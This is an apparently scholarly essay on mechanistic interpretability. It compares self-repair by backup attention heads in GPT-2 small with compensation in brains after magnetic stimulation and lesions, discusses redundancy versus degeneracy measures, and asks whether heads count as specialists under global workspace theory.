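The counterpart in transformers would be two models, trained from different random starting points, that produce "Mary" by different means. This possibility complicates the comparison of Pythia models of different sizes, because the differences in how many heads responded may reflect size or may reflect individual variation like that between two crabs.

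### Disrupting a healthy brain for a few minutes

Ablating an attention head is sudden and reversible, so its closest match in neuroscience is the temporary disruption of a brain area. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a researcher holds a coil against a volunteer's scalp and induces brief currents in the cortex beneath it. Slow, repeated pulses leave the area less excitable for some minutes.

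In *Functionally-specific reorganisation in human dorsal premotor cortex*, O'Shea, Johansen-Berg and colleagues (2007) stimulated an area of the left hemisphere that specialises in choosing between actions, using one pulse per second for 15 minutes. Their 11 volunteers still chose as well as before, even though the stimulation had made the motor system measurably less excitable. The matching area in the right hemisphere and connected areas near the midline became more active when the volunteers had to choose an action, but not when they merely carried one out. Stimulating a different area on the left did not produce the same pattern.

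A second round of stimulation, this time over the right-hand area, impaired performance, which showed that the extra activity was not just a side effect. The experiment therefore has the main elements of conditional co-ablation: disrupting the primary area, seeing what responds, and then disrupting that too. It also includes the control for unrelated damage. Unlike ablation, though, magnetic pulses weaken an area rather than remove its output, and 11 people is a small sample.

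Language areas respond in a similar way. In *Perturbation of the left inferior frontal gyrus triggers adaptive plasticity*, Hartwigsen, Saur and colleagues (2013) disrupted part of volunteers' left frontal lobe and had them repeat real and invented words. When people repeated invented words, the matching area on the right had a stronger excitatory influence on the disrupted area, and the stronger this influence, the faster they responded. This favours the view that the right-hand area actively helps over the view that it is merely free from inhibition. However, the evidence is correlational, and the researchers estimated the influence from brain scans rather than by intervening on it.

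Not every brain area has a substitute. *Rapid short-term reorganization in the language network* reports that disrupting an area that deals with meaning made neighbouring areas, which deal with the sounds of words, more active. Disrupting a sound area impaired performance and produced no such increase anywhere. Similarly, name movers have evident backups, but it is less clear whether previous-token heads do.

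Correlations between extra activity and speed are hard to interpret, because researchers have taken opposite correlations as evidence of compensation. In *Adaptive Plasticity in the Healthy Language Network*, an experiment on the left temporal lobe, the people who responded fastest had the largest increase on the right, apparently because the increase helped. In *Short-term modulation of the lesioned language network*, which tested people who had had a stroke, a larger increase on the right went with slower responses. The researchers again inferred compensation, presumably because the people who were most disrupted needed the most help. Both readings are plausible, but if fast and slow responses count equally as evidence for compensation, response times can't be used to test for it. A second disruption, like the one over the right premotor area, can show whether the extra activity is helping.

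"Rapid" in these studies means minutes. Kornysheva and Schubotz (2011), in *Impairment of Auditory-Motor Timing and Compensatory Reorganization after Ventral Premotor Cortex Stimulation*, had 16 volunteers tap in time to a beat and found that stimulation made them less accurate in the first part of the session that followed. In *Low-Frequency TMS Results in Condition-Related Dynamic Activation Changes*, performance was steady throughout the session, but an area opposite the stimulated one became more active only late in it. The extra activity therefore can't explain why people did well at the start.

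Single neurons can respond faster. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment on mice in which researchers marked the 6% of neurons in part of the hippocampus that had been active in a place where the animals received cocaine. When they silenced these neurons with light, previously quiet neurons immediately became active. The new group formed a different map of the place, and the animals later stopped preferring that place. Other cells can thus become active immediately without preserving the function, so a head becoming active after an ablation isn't enough to show that it is a backup.

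### When sudden silencing misleads

Temporary disruption can also make an area look more important than it is. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When they used a drug to silence a small part of the motor cortex in five rats, the rats could no longer do the task properly. But other rats performed normally 5 to 10 days after their motor cortex was permanently destroyed, without any practice in between. One rat that went through both procedures failed under the lowest dose of the drug but did well ten days after losing the whole area.

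According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the discovery began when one of the researchers accidentally damaged a rat's motor cortex while injecting the drug, then decided to destroy the area completely to see what would happen.

To find the cause, Otchy and colleagues turned to zebra finches, whose song circuits are better understood. An area called Nif sends signals to another, HVC, which is thought to produce the timing of the song. Five birds with permanent damage to Nif sang normally when they started singing again two days later. In five others, the researchers silenced Nif with the drug, and within 20 minutes the birds were singing something like the babble of a young finch. The same dose given slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the change in song was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

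The researchers then tried to record from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side, and succeeded in four of eleven birds. Activity in HVC dropped immediately, and the first songs afterwards were partly garbled. HVC's resting activity recovered about two thirds of the loss in three to four hours. The song was back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of activity during singing had returned by the third. The initial disturbance was greater when more of Nif had been destroyed.

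Their explanation is that HVC had been producing the song all along but needed excitatory input from Nif. They simulated HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons sets off the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons stayed below their firing threshold, and the chain slowed or broke off. Once the neurons had become more sensitive, the chain ran normally again. HVC only had to adjust to the loss of Nif, so no area took over a job from it.

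Zero ablation can mislead in a similar way, because it also removes any constant part of a head's output that later components rely on, which mean ablation leaves in place. Neuroscientists call a brain area's role permissive if other areas merely need its input in order to work, and instructive if it supplies specific information. In these terms, mean ablation preserves a head's permissive contribution, to the extent that it is constant, and removes most of its instructive one.

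Otchy and colleagues infer from recovery without practice that the skill was stored outside the destroyed areas from the beginning, because they reason that a different circuit would need practice to take over. The magnetic stimulation experiments cast doubt on this, since a second area can apparently take on more of a familiar task within minutes. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* therefore leaves open whether recovery after a permanent lesion means that the area was never directly involved or that another one compensated. For the finches, the recordings from HVC are good evidence that the area was never directly involved, but there are no such recordings for the rats.

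Recovery without practice has appeared in more than one experiment. Caltech's *Birds Overcome Brain Damage to Sing Again* reports that finches also regained their songs without practising after researchers disabled some of the neurons involved.

Bence Ölveczky, who led the work on rats and finches, told Scientific American that manipulating a circuit may show what it can do without showing what it normally does. The same caution applies to backup heads. An ablation can show that a head is able to copy names when the name movers are removed, but researchers have to observe the head in an intact model on ordinary text to learn whether it normally does this. Rushing and Nanda did so and found the backups copying names there too.

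### What carries over to transformers

The main differences concern how long compensation takes, what changes and which parts can respond.

| | Recovery after a stroke | Magnetic stimulation | Ablation of a head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Days to months | Minutes | One forward pass |
| What changes | Connections, sensitivity of neurons, habits | Activity and short-lived changes in connections | Activations only, with fixed weights |
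| What can respond | Any connected area, including the damaged one | Any connected area, including the stimulated one | Only components after the head |
| Extent of the damage | Irregular, often partial | A weakened area | Exact replacement of one output |

Most recovery from stroke involves relearning, so it has no counterpart in self-repair. A fair comparison would be a model trained further after an ablation. Relearning includes the shift of language from the left hemisphere to the right and back over several months, as well as patients finding new ways of doing old tasks. Slow damage gives the brain even more time to adapt. A stroke several centimetres wide would be hard to overlook, but Frisch notes that a slowly growing tumour may reach that width before anyone notices it, and then often because of a seizure rather than any loss of ability.

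The adjustment in HVC doesn't apply to transformers either, because their components can't change their sensitivity over hours. The final normalisation is a partial exception, since it can amplify every remaining contribution after an ablation. Both mechanisms restore strength without moving a function from one part to another. But the normalisation acts immediately and affects all contributions alike, whereas the neurons in HVC regained a precise pattern.

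Brains and transformers also differ in the directions signals can travel. Brain areas mostly send signals to each other both ways, which allowed the right frontal lobe to support the disrupted area on the left. Within a transformer's forward pass, no other component can help an ablated head. A later head has to write the missing information itself, and a head in the same layer or an earlier one can't respond at all, even if it could do the same job. A transformer may therefore contain capable substitutes that ablation never reveals. The absence of self-repair is weaker evidence that a head is irreplaceable than the absence of recovery is for a brain area, because help could come from more places in the brain.

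The effect of combined damage is the finding that carries over best to attention heads, since it concerns what two parts can do and not how compensation develops. Permanent lesions are still an imperfect model, because a person who loses two areas may do badly either because neither can cover for the other or because too little of the brain is left to relearn the task. The state of the brain before the injury is also unknown, and the weeks between injury and testing are full of practice. In the premotor experiment, the disruptions were only minutes apart, which left little time for learning, so the right premotor area could probably choose actions before the left was disrupted.

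Researchers could separate immediate compensation from compensation through later learning far more cleanly in a transformer than in a patient. They could remove GPT-2 small's name mover heads, record which heads respond at once, and then train the damaged model briefly on ordinary text. If the same backup heads became stronger, later learning would build on the immediate response. If other heads took over, perhaps in earlier layers that could not respond during the first pass, self-repair would be a poor predictor of which heads perform the function after retraining.

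## Testing whether backup heads are redundant or degenerate

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are redundant if they are near-copies of the name movers, like a second engine on a boat. If they are heads of a different kind, like oars on a sailboat, they may be degenerate.

### What degeneracy requires

Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally reviewed degeneracy across biology in 2001 and linked it to how systems come about. Whitacre (2010) explains their reasoning in *Degeneracy*. Engineers usually give each part one function and add duplicates for safety, because such a system is easy to understand and control. Evolution assigns no functions in advance, so living things end up with parts that have several functions, some of them overlapping.

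Whitacre and Bender require that degenerate parts be interchangeable in only some conditions. One of Whitacre's examples is a family of yeast genes whose proteins normally have separate roles in development but can perform each other's functions when the cell makes more or less of them. In another, cells have two pathways for breaking down glucose. Either can substitute for the other, but their overall effects on the cell differ.

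Nobody assigns functions to attention heads either. Wang and colleagues thought training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that parts may well look redundant when someone studies only one of a model's tasks. Heads that are interchangeable on Mary-and-John sentences but behave differently on other text would be degenerate by Whitacre's definition.

(Machine-learning researchers also use the word in an unrelated sense. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), it refers to the ways in which a model's weights can change without affecting its training loss.)

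### The formulas

In 1999 Edelman, Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns proposed a way to measure degeneracy, which Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, restate and test. It starts from entropy, written $H$, which is the uncertainty about the state of something. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between some parts of a system and its output is

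$$MI(X_j^k;O) = H(X_j^k) + H(O) - H(X_j^k,O)$$

Here $X$ is a system of $n$ parts, $X_j^k$ is the $j$-th subset of $k$ parts, and $O$ is the output. The last term is the joint entropy of the subset and the output. If the subset and the output are statistically independent, their mutual information is zero.

Mutual information has no direction, so it can't show whether the parts affect the output or the output affects the parts. The experimenter therefore disturbs the chosen parts at random and measures how much the output then depends on them. A superscript $P$ marks this version. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, a paper on the control of movement, give the formulas for redundancy $R$ and degeneracy $D_N$ side by side:

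$$R(X;O) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} MI^{P}(X_i^1;O) - MI^{P}(X;O)$$

$$D_N(X;O) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\langle MI^{P}(X_j^k;O)\rangle - \frac{k}{n}\,MI^{P}(X;O)\right]$$

Redundancy is the sum of the information each part carries alone, minus the information all the parts carry together. In the formula for degeneracy, the angle brackets denote an average over all subsets of size $k$. The second term is the information a subset of that size would carry if information grew in proportion to the number of parts. Degeneracy is high when small groups of parts carry more than their proportional share.

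Suppose, for example, that there are three light switches, and flipping a switch reverses every lamp it controls. The experimenter flips the chosen switches at random and leaves the others alone. All figures in the table are in bits.

| Arrangement | One switch | Two switches | All three | $R$ | $D_N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each switch controls its own lamp | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All three control the same lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
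| A controls lamp 1, B controls lamp 2, C controls both | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The second arrangement is pure redundancy, because the switches are interchangeable. In the third, no two switches have the same effect, yet any two can produce every combination of lamps, so the system can lose any one of them. The third arrangement is much closer to degeneracy, but it has the same $D_N$ as the second. Paclet and Duprat maintain that a fully redundant system is not degenerate, but the formula still gives exact copies a positive score.

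The redundancy and degeneracy scores are easier to tell apart in larger systems. Seven switches that all control one lamp have a redundancy of 6 and a degeneracy of 3. If each of the seven controls a different combination of three lamps, redundancy falls to 4 and degeneracy rises to 5.8. With only two parts, $D_N$ is always half of $R$, so this measure can't distinguish degeneracy from redundancy when heads are compared two at a time.

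### Why one output is not enough

Suppose someone watches only lamp 1 in the third arrangement. Switches A and C both reverse it, so they look like duplicates, with a redundancy of 1 bit. If the person watches both lamps, the redundancy of the same switches drops to zero, because A reverses one lamp and C reverses both.

The measure also doesn't reflect how a switch works inside. A touch-sensitive switch and a mechanical one that control the same lamp would receive the same score, even though they could respond differently to someone wearing gloves. To find out whether two parts are more than duplicates, researchers need to measure several outputs, test several conditions, or both.

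Most of the evidence on backup heads comes from a single measure, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", which leaves out nearly all of the heads' effect on the model's scores. Gong and colleagues calculated that, for each of the eight backup heads, less than 1% of this effect, measured by squared size, lay along the difference between the two names. The rest may include other useful effects, but it may also be a by-product of copying "Mary", such as higher scores for similar names.

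Paclet and Duprat propose calculating degeneracy twice, once for muscle activity and once for the resulting movement. They expect a higher score for movement, since different combinations of muscle forces can move a limb in the same way. The equivalent for GPT-2 small would be to calculate it once for the scores of the whole vocabulary and once for the logit difference. A large gap between the two degeneracy scores would mean that the heads have varied effects that all favour "Mary".

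$R$ is overlap minus synergy, the information that parts carry only in combination, so it may be zero even when there is a good deal of both. Kocaoglu and Alexander found a problem with $D_N$ when they applied it to simulated gene networks with ten on-off nodes. Cutting connections raised the score, apparently because isolated nodes never changed state and the measure can't distinguish a constant output from a robust one. Once they gave every node a small chance of flipping at random, cutting connections lowered the score, as expected. Some individual networks also had negative scores, which have no clear biological meaning.

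They add that the calculation is infeasible for even moderately large networks, since 100 on-off nodes have $2^{100}$ possible states. This rules out measuring all of GPT-2 small's 144 heads together. But the three name movers and eight backups form only 2,047 subsets, and researchers could disturb each one. Estimating the entropies would be harder, because a head outputs a long list of numbers, and the amount of data required grows quickly with the length of the list.

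### Degeneracy as uncertainty

Sajid and colleagues define both terms differently in their 2020 paper on active inference, a theory in which the brain constantly updates its beliefs about the causes of what it senses. If $P(s)$ is the probability of a cause $s$ before an observation and $Q(s)$ is its probability afterwards, then

$$\underbrace{D_{KL}[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)]}_{\text{redundancy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[-\log P(s)]}_{\text{cost}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[-\log Q(s)]}_{\text{degeneracy}}$$

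where $\mathbb{E}_Q$ is an average weighted by the later probabilities. Degeneracy is the uncertainty about the cause that remains after the observation. Redundancy is the distance that beliefs had to move to accommodate it.

Their example is lifting a cup. Suppose the left and right hands are equally likely beforehand to be used. If we learn only that somebody lifted the cup, the hands remain equally likely, so degeneracy is 1 bit and redundancy is zero. If we see that the right hand lifted it, degeneracy is zero and redundancy is 1 bit. The cost is 1 bit in both cases.

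The analogous question for the model is how uncertain someone who sees it answer "Mary" should be about which heads produced the answer. Answering that would require a prior probability for each combination of heads, and it isn't obvious where to get one. Sajid and colleagues also hold that neither quantity belongs to any particular part of the brain. Their definitions may suit a theory of the whole brain, but they don't help much in deciding whether eight particular heads are copies of three others.

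### Three conditions for a test

Paclet and Duprat also say that, to establish degeneracy, researchers must identify several solutions that produce the same behaviour, find out how each is organised internally, and test them in contexts they were not selected for.

A well-known 2004 study of the crustacean stomach rhythm may meet only part of this standard. Researchers simulated about 20 million versions of a circuit, and about 2% met all fifteen criteria for a realistic rhythm. This is ample evidence that many versions of the circuit can produce the rhythm. But the researchers ran each version in only one condition, so the study can't show whether the successful ones would respond differently to a change.

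Another crab circuit can produce nearly the same rhythm by two mechanisms. One hormone makes the two rhythms diverge, while a signal from a sensory neuron affects both alike. Paclet and Duprat conclude that the mechanisms are degenerate with respect to the hormone and redundant with respect to the sensory signal. They compare degeneracy to solubility, which a substance has only relative to a particular solvent. By the same reasoning, backup heads can be called degenerate only with respect to a specified output and kind of disturbance.

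### When are two heads structurally different?

The heads in GPT-2 small all have the same design, with four weight matrices of the same size, but differ in their weights and their layer. Every takeover by another head is redundancy if "structure" means the design, and degeneracy if it means the exact weights, since no two heads have the same ones. Neither definition is much use, because the answer is fixed before anyone runs an experiment.

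Biologists have the same difficulty. Paclet and Duprat discuss a published illustration in which a neuron receives input from four others. In the first version, each input is strong enough to make the neuron fire, and the inputs are classed as redundant. In the second, the inputs are weaker and unequal, so only certain combinations make the neuron fire, and those combinations are classed as degenerate. The four input neurons are the same in both versions, and the classification changes only because the strength of the connections is treated as part of the structure.

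For heads, a sensible compromise is to compare what the weights do, that is, which positions a head attends to for a given input and what it writes when it attends to them. Two heads that match on both are copies for practical purposes, even if their weights differ in detail. The layer also matters because it determines a head's input, so two heads with identical weights could behave quite differently in layers 9 and 11.

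### What researchers have measured so far

No study seems to have calculated $D_N$ for attention heads. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) comes closest. It separates the contributions of ten heads in GPT-2 small to the Mary-and-John task into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. The contributions of two name movers, or of two inhibition heads, mostly overlap. The strongest synergy is between an induction head and an inhibition head, which makes sense because inhibition heads use the output of induction heads. However, the ten heads come from five kinds that do not include the backups, and measuring pairs cannot show how overlap changes as more heads are considered together.

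*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) found redundancy in every group of three heads it measured, in all three of its models. But its results concern heads in early layers, and the name movers and backups are in late ones. Its scores for pairs were also positive, but they could not have been negative, because a pair's score equals its mutual information. The study also measures how much information heads share, whereas Tononi and his co-authors measured what the parts do to an output.

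Other work gives better evidence on whether heads have several functions, as degeneracy requires. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) uses a head's weights to infer what the head would write for a given token. By this method, the three name movers in GPT-2 small copy names, as expected, but each also implements many other relations between words. In GPT-2 medium, earlier researchers had found one set of heads that copies names in the Mary-and-John task and another that copies colours in a task about coloured objects. The heads' weights suggest that both sets can copy names.

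The colour-copying heads are a promising case of degeneracy, because they appear to share an ability with the name-copying heads and use it differently. But weights show only what a head could do, so testing this would still require removing the name-copying heads and seeing whether the colour-copying heads take over.

### The eight backup heads compared

Wang and colleagues label each head by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from 0. The name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. A head can respond only to changes in earlier layers, and the last column of the table follows from this.

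| Backup head | Behaviour in the intact model | Name movers whose removal it can respond to |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Attends to "Mary" and copies it, much like a name mover | None |
| 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Same as 9.0 | 9.6 and 9.9 |
| 10.2 | Attends equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copies both | 9.6 and 9.9 |
| 11.9 | Same as 10.2 | All three |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and mainly copies it | All three |
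| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" | None |

Two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, are therefore not backups in the strict sense. Their output is exactly the same with or without the name movers, although later MLP layers and the final normalisation may change its effect. They are on the list because Wang and colleagues chose heads by the size of their effect after the name movers were removed, not by how much that effect had grown.

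Wang and colleagues contradict themselves about what head 9.7 writes. They say in one place that it copies the second "John", and in another that it writes negatively, which presumably means it lowers the score of "John". The second description fits better, because they selected heads that help "Mary", and copying "John" would do the opposite.

Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are useful for comparison because they receive exactly the same input as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, so any difference in behaviour must come from their weights. Head 9.0 behaves much like the name movers, which suggests redundancy. Head 9.7 attends to a different word and probably helps by lowering the wrong name's score instead of raising the right one's. That looks like degeneracy, where different mechanisms produce the same result, but 9.7 works this way all the time and doesn't take over from another head.

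The later heads, 10.2, 11.9 and 11.2, are harder to judge. They may copy "John" in the intact model because of their weights, or because name movers have already added "Mary" to the residual stream. Similarly, two identical heaters with thermostats can behave differently if one comes on first and warms the room.

Rushing and Nanda's finding that backup heads copy names when given the name movers' input nearly distinguishes between these explanations. At least part of the difference between the two groups therefore seems to come from their input, which favours redundancy. The backups' copying of names in ordinary text also favours redundancy. It would help to know whether the heads that copy "John" in the intact model respond to the name movers' input as strongly as those that already resemble name movers.

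Gong and colleagues provide further evidence that some backups are near-copies. They compiled a second list of backups without removing any heads, by looking for heads that attend from the end of the sentence to the right name and whose weights copy names. The three that contributed most were the known name movers. Of five that contributed little, three were on Wang and colleagues' list, and the other two were heads 11.1 and 11.6. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the direct contribution of these weaker heads rose by 0.19 logits, compared with 0.05 for similar heads in the same layers.

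Head 10.6 is typical of the near-copies. In the intact model, it gives "Mary" 29% of its attention at the end of the sentence, compared with an average of about 3% for heads outside the two groups, but it adds only 0.07 logits to that name's lead. Without the name movers, it adds 0.21, so it seems to do the same job more strongly.

### Do they meet the conditions?

GPT-2 small as a whole meets the first of Paclet and Duprat's conditions, because it finds the right name with or without its name movers. It is less clear that the eight backups are a solution on their own, since the model's other heads change about as much as the backups do.

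The second condition, known internal organisation, is only partly met. Wang and colleagues recorded where the backup heads attend and which names they copy, but say they did not investigate the differences thoroughly. They also described the heads in the intact model. We would need the same description after the removal to know how the second solution works, especially for the heads that had been copying "John".

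Researchers have hardly begun to test the third condition. Removing the name movers doesn't count as a new context, because Wang and colleagues selected the backups by doing exactly that. Copying names in ordinary text does count, but it shows only that the two groups overlap there too. Degeneracy requires a context in which the two groups differ for reasons other than their input.

If the backups had important jobs of their own, removing them should change the model's predictions on text unrelated to the task. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with the eight backups and used KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical, to measure the change on unrelated text. It was 0.09, compared with 0.24 when they removed the name movers with eight random heads. The backups therefore seem to matter less elsewhere than most heads do, which counts somewhat against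 degeneracy. But other heads may have compensated, and the unrelated text may rarely have required what the backups do.

A better test would use the two signals that steer the name movers away from "John": the position of the first "John" and, less importantly, the name itself. Wang and colleagues changed each signal separately by replacing the output of the inhibition heads. The usual lead of "Mary" over "John" fell from 3.55 logits to 1.77 when the name signal pointed to "Mary" instead of "John". When the position signal pointed to the wrong place, "John" led by 0.99. If this were repeated without the name movers, backup heads that are near-copies of them should depend on the two signals in about the same proportion as the name movers did. Heads that find "Mary" in another way might depend mainly on the name, or on neither signal.

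Whitacre's account suggests a further test. He imagines workers who can each do two jobs but only one at a time. When one job needs more workers, some move over from another, and others can fill the places they leave. A head has a similar limit, because attention it gives to one word is not available for the rest. If the backup heads have other jobs, they should do those jobs worse when the name movers are missing, at least in sentences that require both the other job and name moving at once. If they are only spare name movers, there should be no such decline.

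On present evidence, heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 are better described as redundant than degenerate, because they attend to the same word as the name movers and copy it in the same way. Head 9.7 does something different but can't take over. That leaves 10.2, 11.9 and 11.2 as the only candidates for degenerate backups, and nobody has shown that they would still differ from the name movers if they had the same input. The comparison with degeneracy in brains is therefore unproven for the best-studied backup heads, and probably wrong for about half of them.

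## What global workspace theory requires of a specialist, and whether heads meet it

The backup heads in GPT-2 small can copy names when the name movers are removed, whether or not they are near-copies of the name movers. This counts against the name movers as specialists only if a specialist must be the only part that can do its job. The main accounts of global workspace theory don't appear to require this, and they differ a good deal in what they do require.

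### What counts as a specialist

According to Dehaene and Naccache, Baars's specialised processors are also encapsulated, so they can't use information held elsewhere in the brain. In a well-known illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal after you have measured them, because the knowledge that they are equal doesn't reach the visual system. Dehaene and Naccache propose that the workspace evolved to overcome this isolation by letting the processors share information.

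*A Case for AI Consciousness* sets a lower bar, requiring only that modules be "relatively autonomous" and process the information for particular tasks. It cites a 1998 paper that names five main ones: perception, long-term memory, evaluation, attention and motor control. Each is an entire system, far larger in scope than an attention head. At the other extreme, *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) notes that two neurons connected to a small workspace would meet the theory's functional criteria. A head does more than a neuron, so it would easily be big enough, but the example may only show that the criteria are too easy to meet.

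The most explicit list of conditions is in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses, invited by Anthropic, to the study of Claude by Gurnee and colleagues. In one response, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who research AI consciousness and welfare, give four conditions. The system must have several specialised subsystems that do sophisticated work internally and operate in parallel. It must also have a limited workspace, the workspace's contents must be broadcast to all the processors, and its current contents must influence what enters next.

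Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, uses the word "module" without committing to a strict meaning. His examples are turning the sound of speech into words, turning the intention to type a word into finger movements, and remembering ancient Chinese philosophers without also remembering German ones. He says that modules need not meet philosopher Jerry Fodor's full definition, in which encapsulation is central. He also points out that the theory can allow modules to exchange some information outside the workspace. Heads constantly exchange information through the residual stream, so a stricter definition would exclude them.

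These accounts broadly agree on a narrow function, relative independence and parallel operation. None of them says that a specialist must be irreplaceable.

How much this matters for AI depends on how widely one thinks the theory applies. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* reports the philosopher Jonathan Birch's distinction between a cautious and an ambitious interpretation. On the cautious interpretation, a global broadcast network is sufficient for consciousness in healthy adult humans, but nothing follows about other systems. On the ambitious one, specialised modules that compete for access to a workspace are evidence of consciousness in any system. Only the ambitious interpretation gives us a reason to look for specialists in a transformer.

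### How well heads fit

The name movers have a narrow function by most standards. The copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied has an even better documented one, but these are among the best cases for treating heads as specialists.

Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and none receives the others' output. Heads in different layers work in sequence, and the inhibition heads have to finish before the name movers can use their signal. This is probably compatible with the theory, which only needs different processors to be able to work on different things at once. Brain processes also depend on earlier ones.

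It is less clear whether heads work independently. A head reads from a stream to which every earlier component has contributed, which is the opposite of encapsulation. But it can use only a small part of the information there. In GPT-2 small, the stream holds 768 numbers at each position, and a head works with 64-number summaries of them. The name movers also depend on the inhibition heads for input, but a processor can need input and still work independently.

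Competition is harder to find. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), the processors' outputs compete for access to the workspace, whereas a transformer adds every head's output to the residual stream. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that attention in general weighs all positions at once, and that nothing in the design forces representations to compete for limited space. If heads do compete, they must compete for access to something smaller than the whole stream.

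The most serious doubt is whether a head does enough computation to count as a specialist. Butlin and his co-authors want subsystems capable of "sophisticated internal computational work", and a name mover finds a name and copies it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarises the usual division of labour, in which heads mainly move and combine information across positions, while MLP layers often transform it and recall facts. On that description, many heads resemble the nerve fibres between specialists more than the specialists. The copy-suppression head is a partial exception because its job takes several steps, but the job is still very small compared with understanding speech.

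### The case against heads: removal leaves the function intact

The sceptic's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. If a part performs a function, removing the part removes the function.
2. Removing all three name movers costs GPT-2 small only 5% to 11% of its usual lead for the right name.
3. So the function belongs to a pool of heads and not to the name movers.
4. A specialist has a function of its own, so the name movers are not specialists.

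Nobody seems to have published this argument about attention heads in full, although the measurements have been published. The closest published argument is about the brain. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* (de Wit and Matheson, 2022) argues that degeneracy and recovery from damage, among other findings, show that brain areas have no stable functions.

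The best reply is to reject the first step, because what a model can do without a head doesn't show what the head was doing before it was removed. The name movers' large direct effect shows that they were copying the name in the intact model.

The backups already contribute a little to the right name in the intact model, so the name movers never did the work alone. A more careful sceptic would count this against calling them specialists, but heads can share a task and each specialise in it, just as three people who do an office's accounts are all accountants.

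The reply is weaker when many heads each do a little of the work, as seems to be the case with the 34 heads that responded most in Pythia-12B. If those heads also contribute a little to many other tasks, none of them specializes in this one. Checking this would require examining what the 34 heads do on other text.

### The case for heads: brain areas are replaceable too

A defender of heads can appeal to consistency:

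1. Global workspace theory counts the brain's language and motor systems as specialists.
2. Other areas can take over some of their work after damage or disruption.
3. So a specialist can be replaceable.
4. In GPT-2 small the takeover is selective, because the heads that become more important without the name movers mostly don't do so after other losses.
5. Selective takeover is a sign of a distinct function with its own specialists, so the name movers and their backups are specialists.

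This argument also appears to be new, though there is published evidence for each of its factual premises. The comparison with the brain is enough to answer the objection that specialists must be irreplaceable, but it doesn't show that heads are specialists, since many replaceable things aren't. The case that they are specialists depends on their selectivity, which heads that merely oppose the name movers would also show.

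De Wit and Matheson's work suggests the strongest reply, that brain areas aren't specialists either. They cite an experiment in which sighted volunteers wore blindfolds and practised reading braille for five days, and their visual cortex became involved in touch. They also report that damage to one area often impairs both speech and skilled movement, and that arm exercises have improved the language of people recovering from strokes. If areas as well studied as these don't have one job each, the comparison with brains may count against heads as specialists rather than for them.

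But this reply is an objection to global workspace theory as an account of the brain, so nobody who accepts the theory can use it to exclude heads in particular. Butlin et al. call the modular picture of the brain contested and probably idealised. Anyone who relaxes the requirement for brains has to relax it for transformers too.

A better objection from a defender of the theory is that the comparison pairs things of very different sizes. The brain's language system has an enormous number of neurons organised into many cooperating parts. Its closest counterpart in a transformer might be a large group of heads and MLP layers, while a single head might correspond to a small cluster of cells that no workspace theorist would call a processor.

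### What damage can show about function

Neuropsychologists have drawn conclusions about function from brain damage since the nineteenth century. De Wit and Matheson describe a famous patient with damage to the left frontal lobe who lost nearly all his speech but could still understand most of what he heard. Other patients, typically with damage to the left temporal lobe, speak fluently but make little sense and have trouble understanding. Neuropsychologists call this pair of opposite patterns a double dissociation. The first patient alone would prove little, because speaking might be harder than understanding and so be impaired first by any damage. Patients with the reverse pattern make that explanation much less likely.

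The equivalent for heads would be two groups and two tasks, where removing the first group harms only the first task and removing the second group harms only the second. Self-repair can hide this pattern. If both groups have backups, removing either group may harm neither task, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model has no specialists.

Removing the backups as well solves this problem. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and backups together, which harmed name copying much more than it harmed predictions on unrelated text. That result is half of a double dissociation. The other half requires a group of heads for which removing them and their backups harms some other ability but not name copying.

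A double dissociation still wouldn't show which step a part performs. Removing the inhibition heads also harms the model's choice of name, so someone who looked only at the damage might mistake them for name movers, even though they steer other heads and don't copy anything.

De Wit and Matheson raise a deeper problem. They distinguish two ways a part's function can depend on context. In weak contextualism, a part always performs the same computation, but that computation serves different purposes in different tasks. In strong contextualism, which they defend, context also determines which computation the part performs.

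De Wit and Matheson use the example of a truck's pistons, which normally transmit the power of burning fuel to the wheels. When the driver uses the engine brake, the same pistons take power from the wheels to compress air, which slows the truck. The ignition and valve timing, both outside the piston, determine which of these the pistons do. De Wit and Matheson conclude that the piston has no single function that explains both driving and braking. They argue that looking for a more abstract description won't help, because nobody can study every behaviour a part might contribute to, including skills that people have yet to invent.

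The best-studied heads seem to fit weak contextualism. Copy suppression helps in ordinary text and hurts in the Mary-and-John task, but the head computes the same thing in both. Similarly, the backup heads copy names when they receive the name movers' input, which suggests that their computation stays the same and only their input changes.

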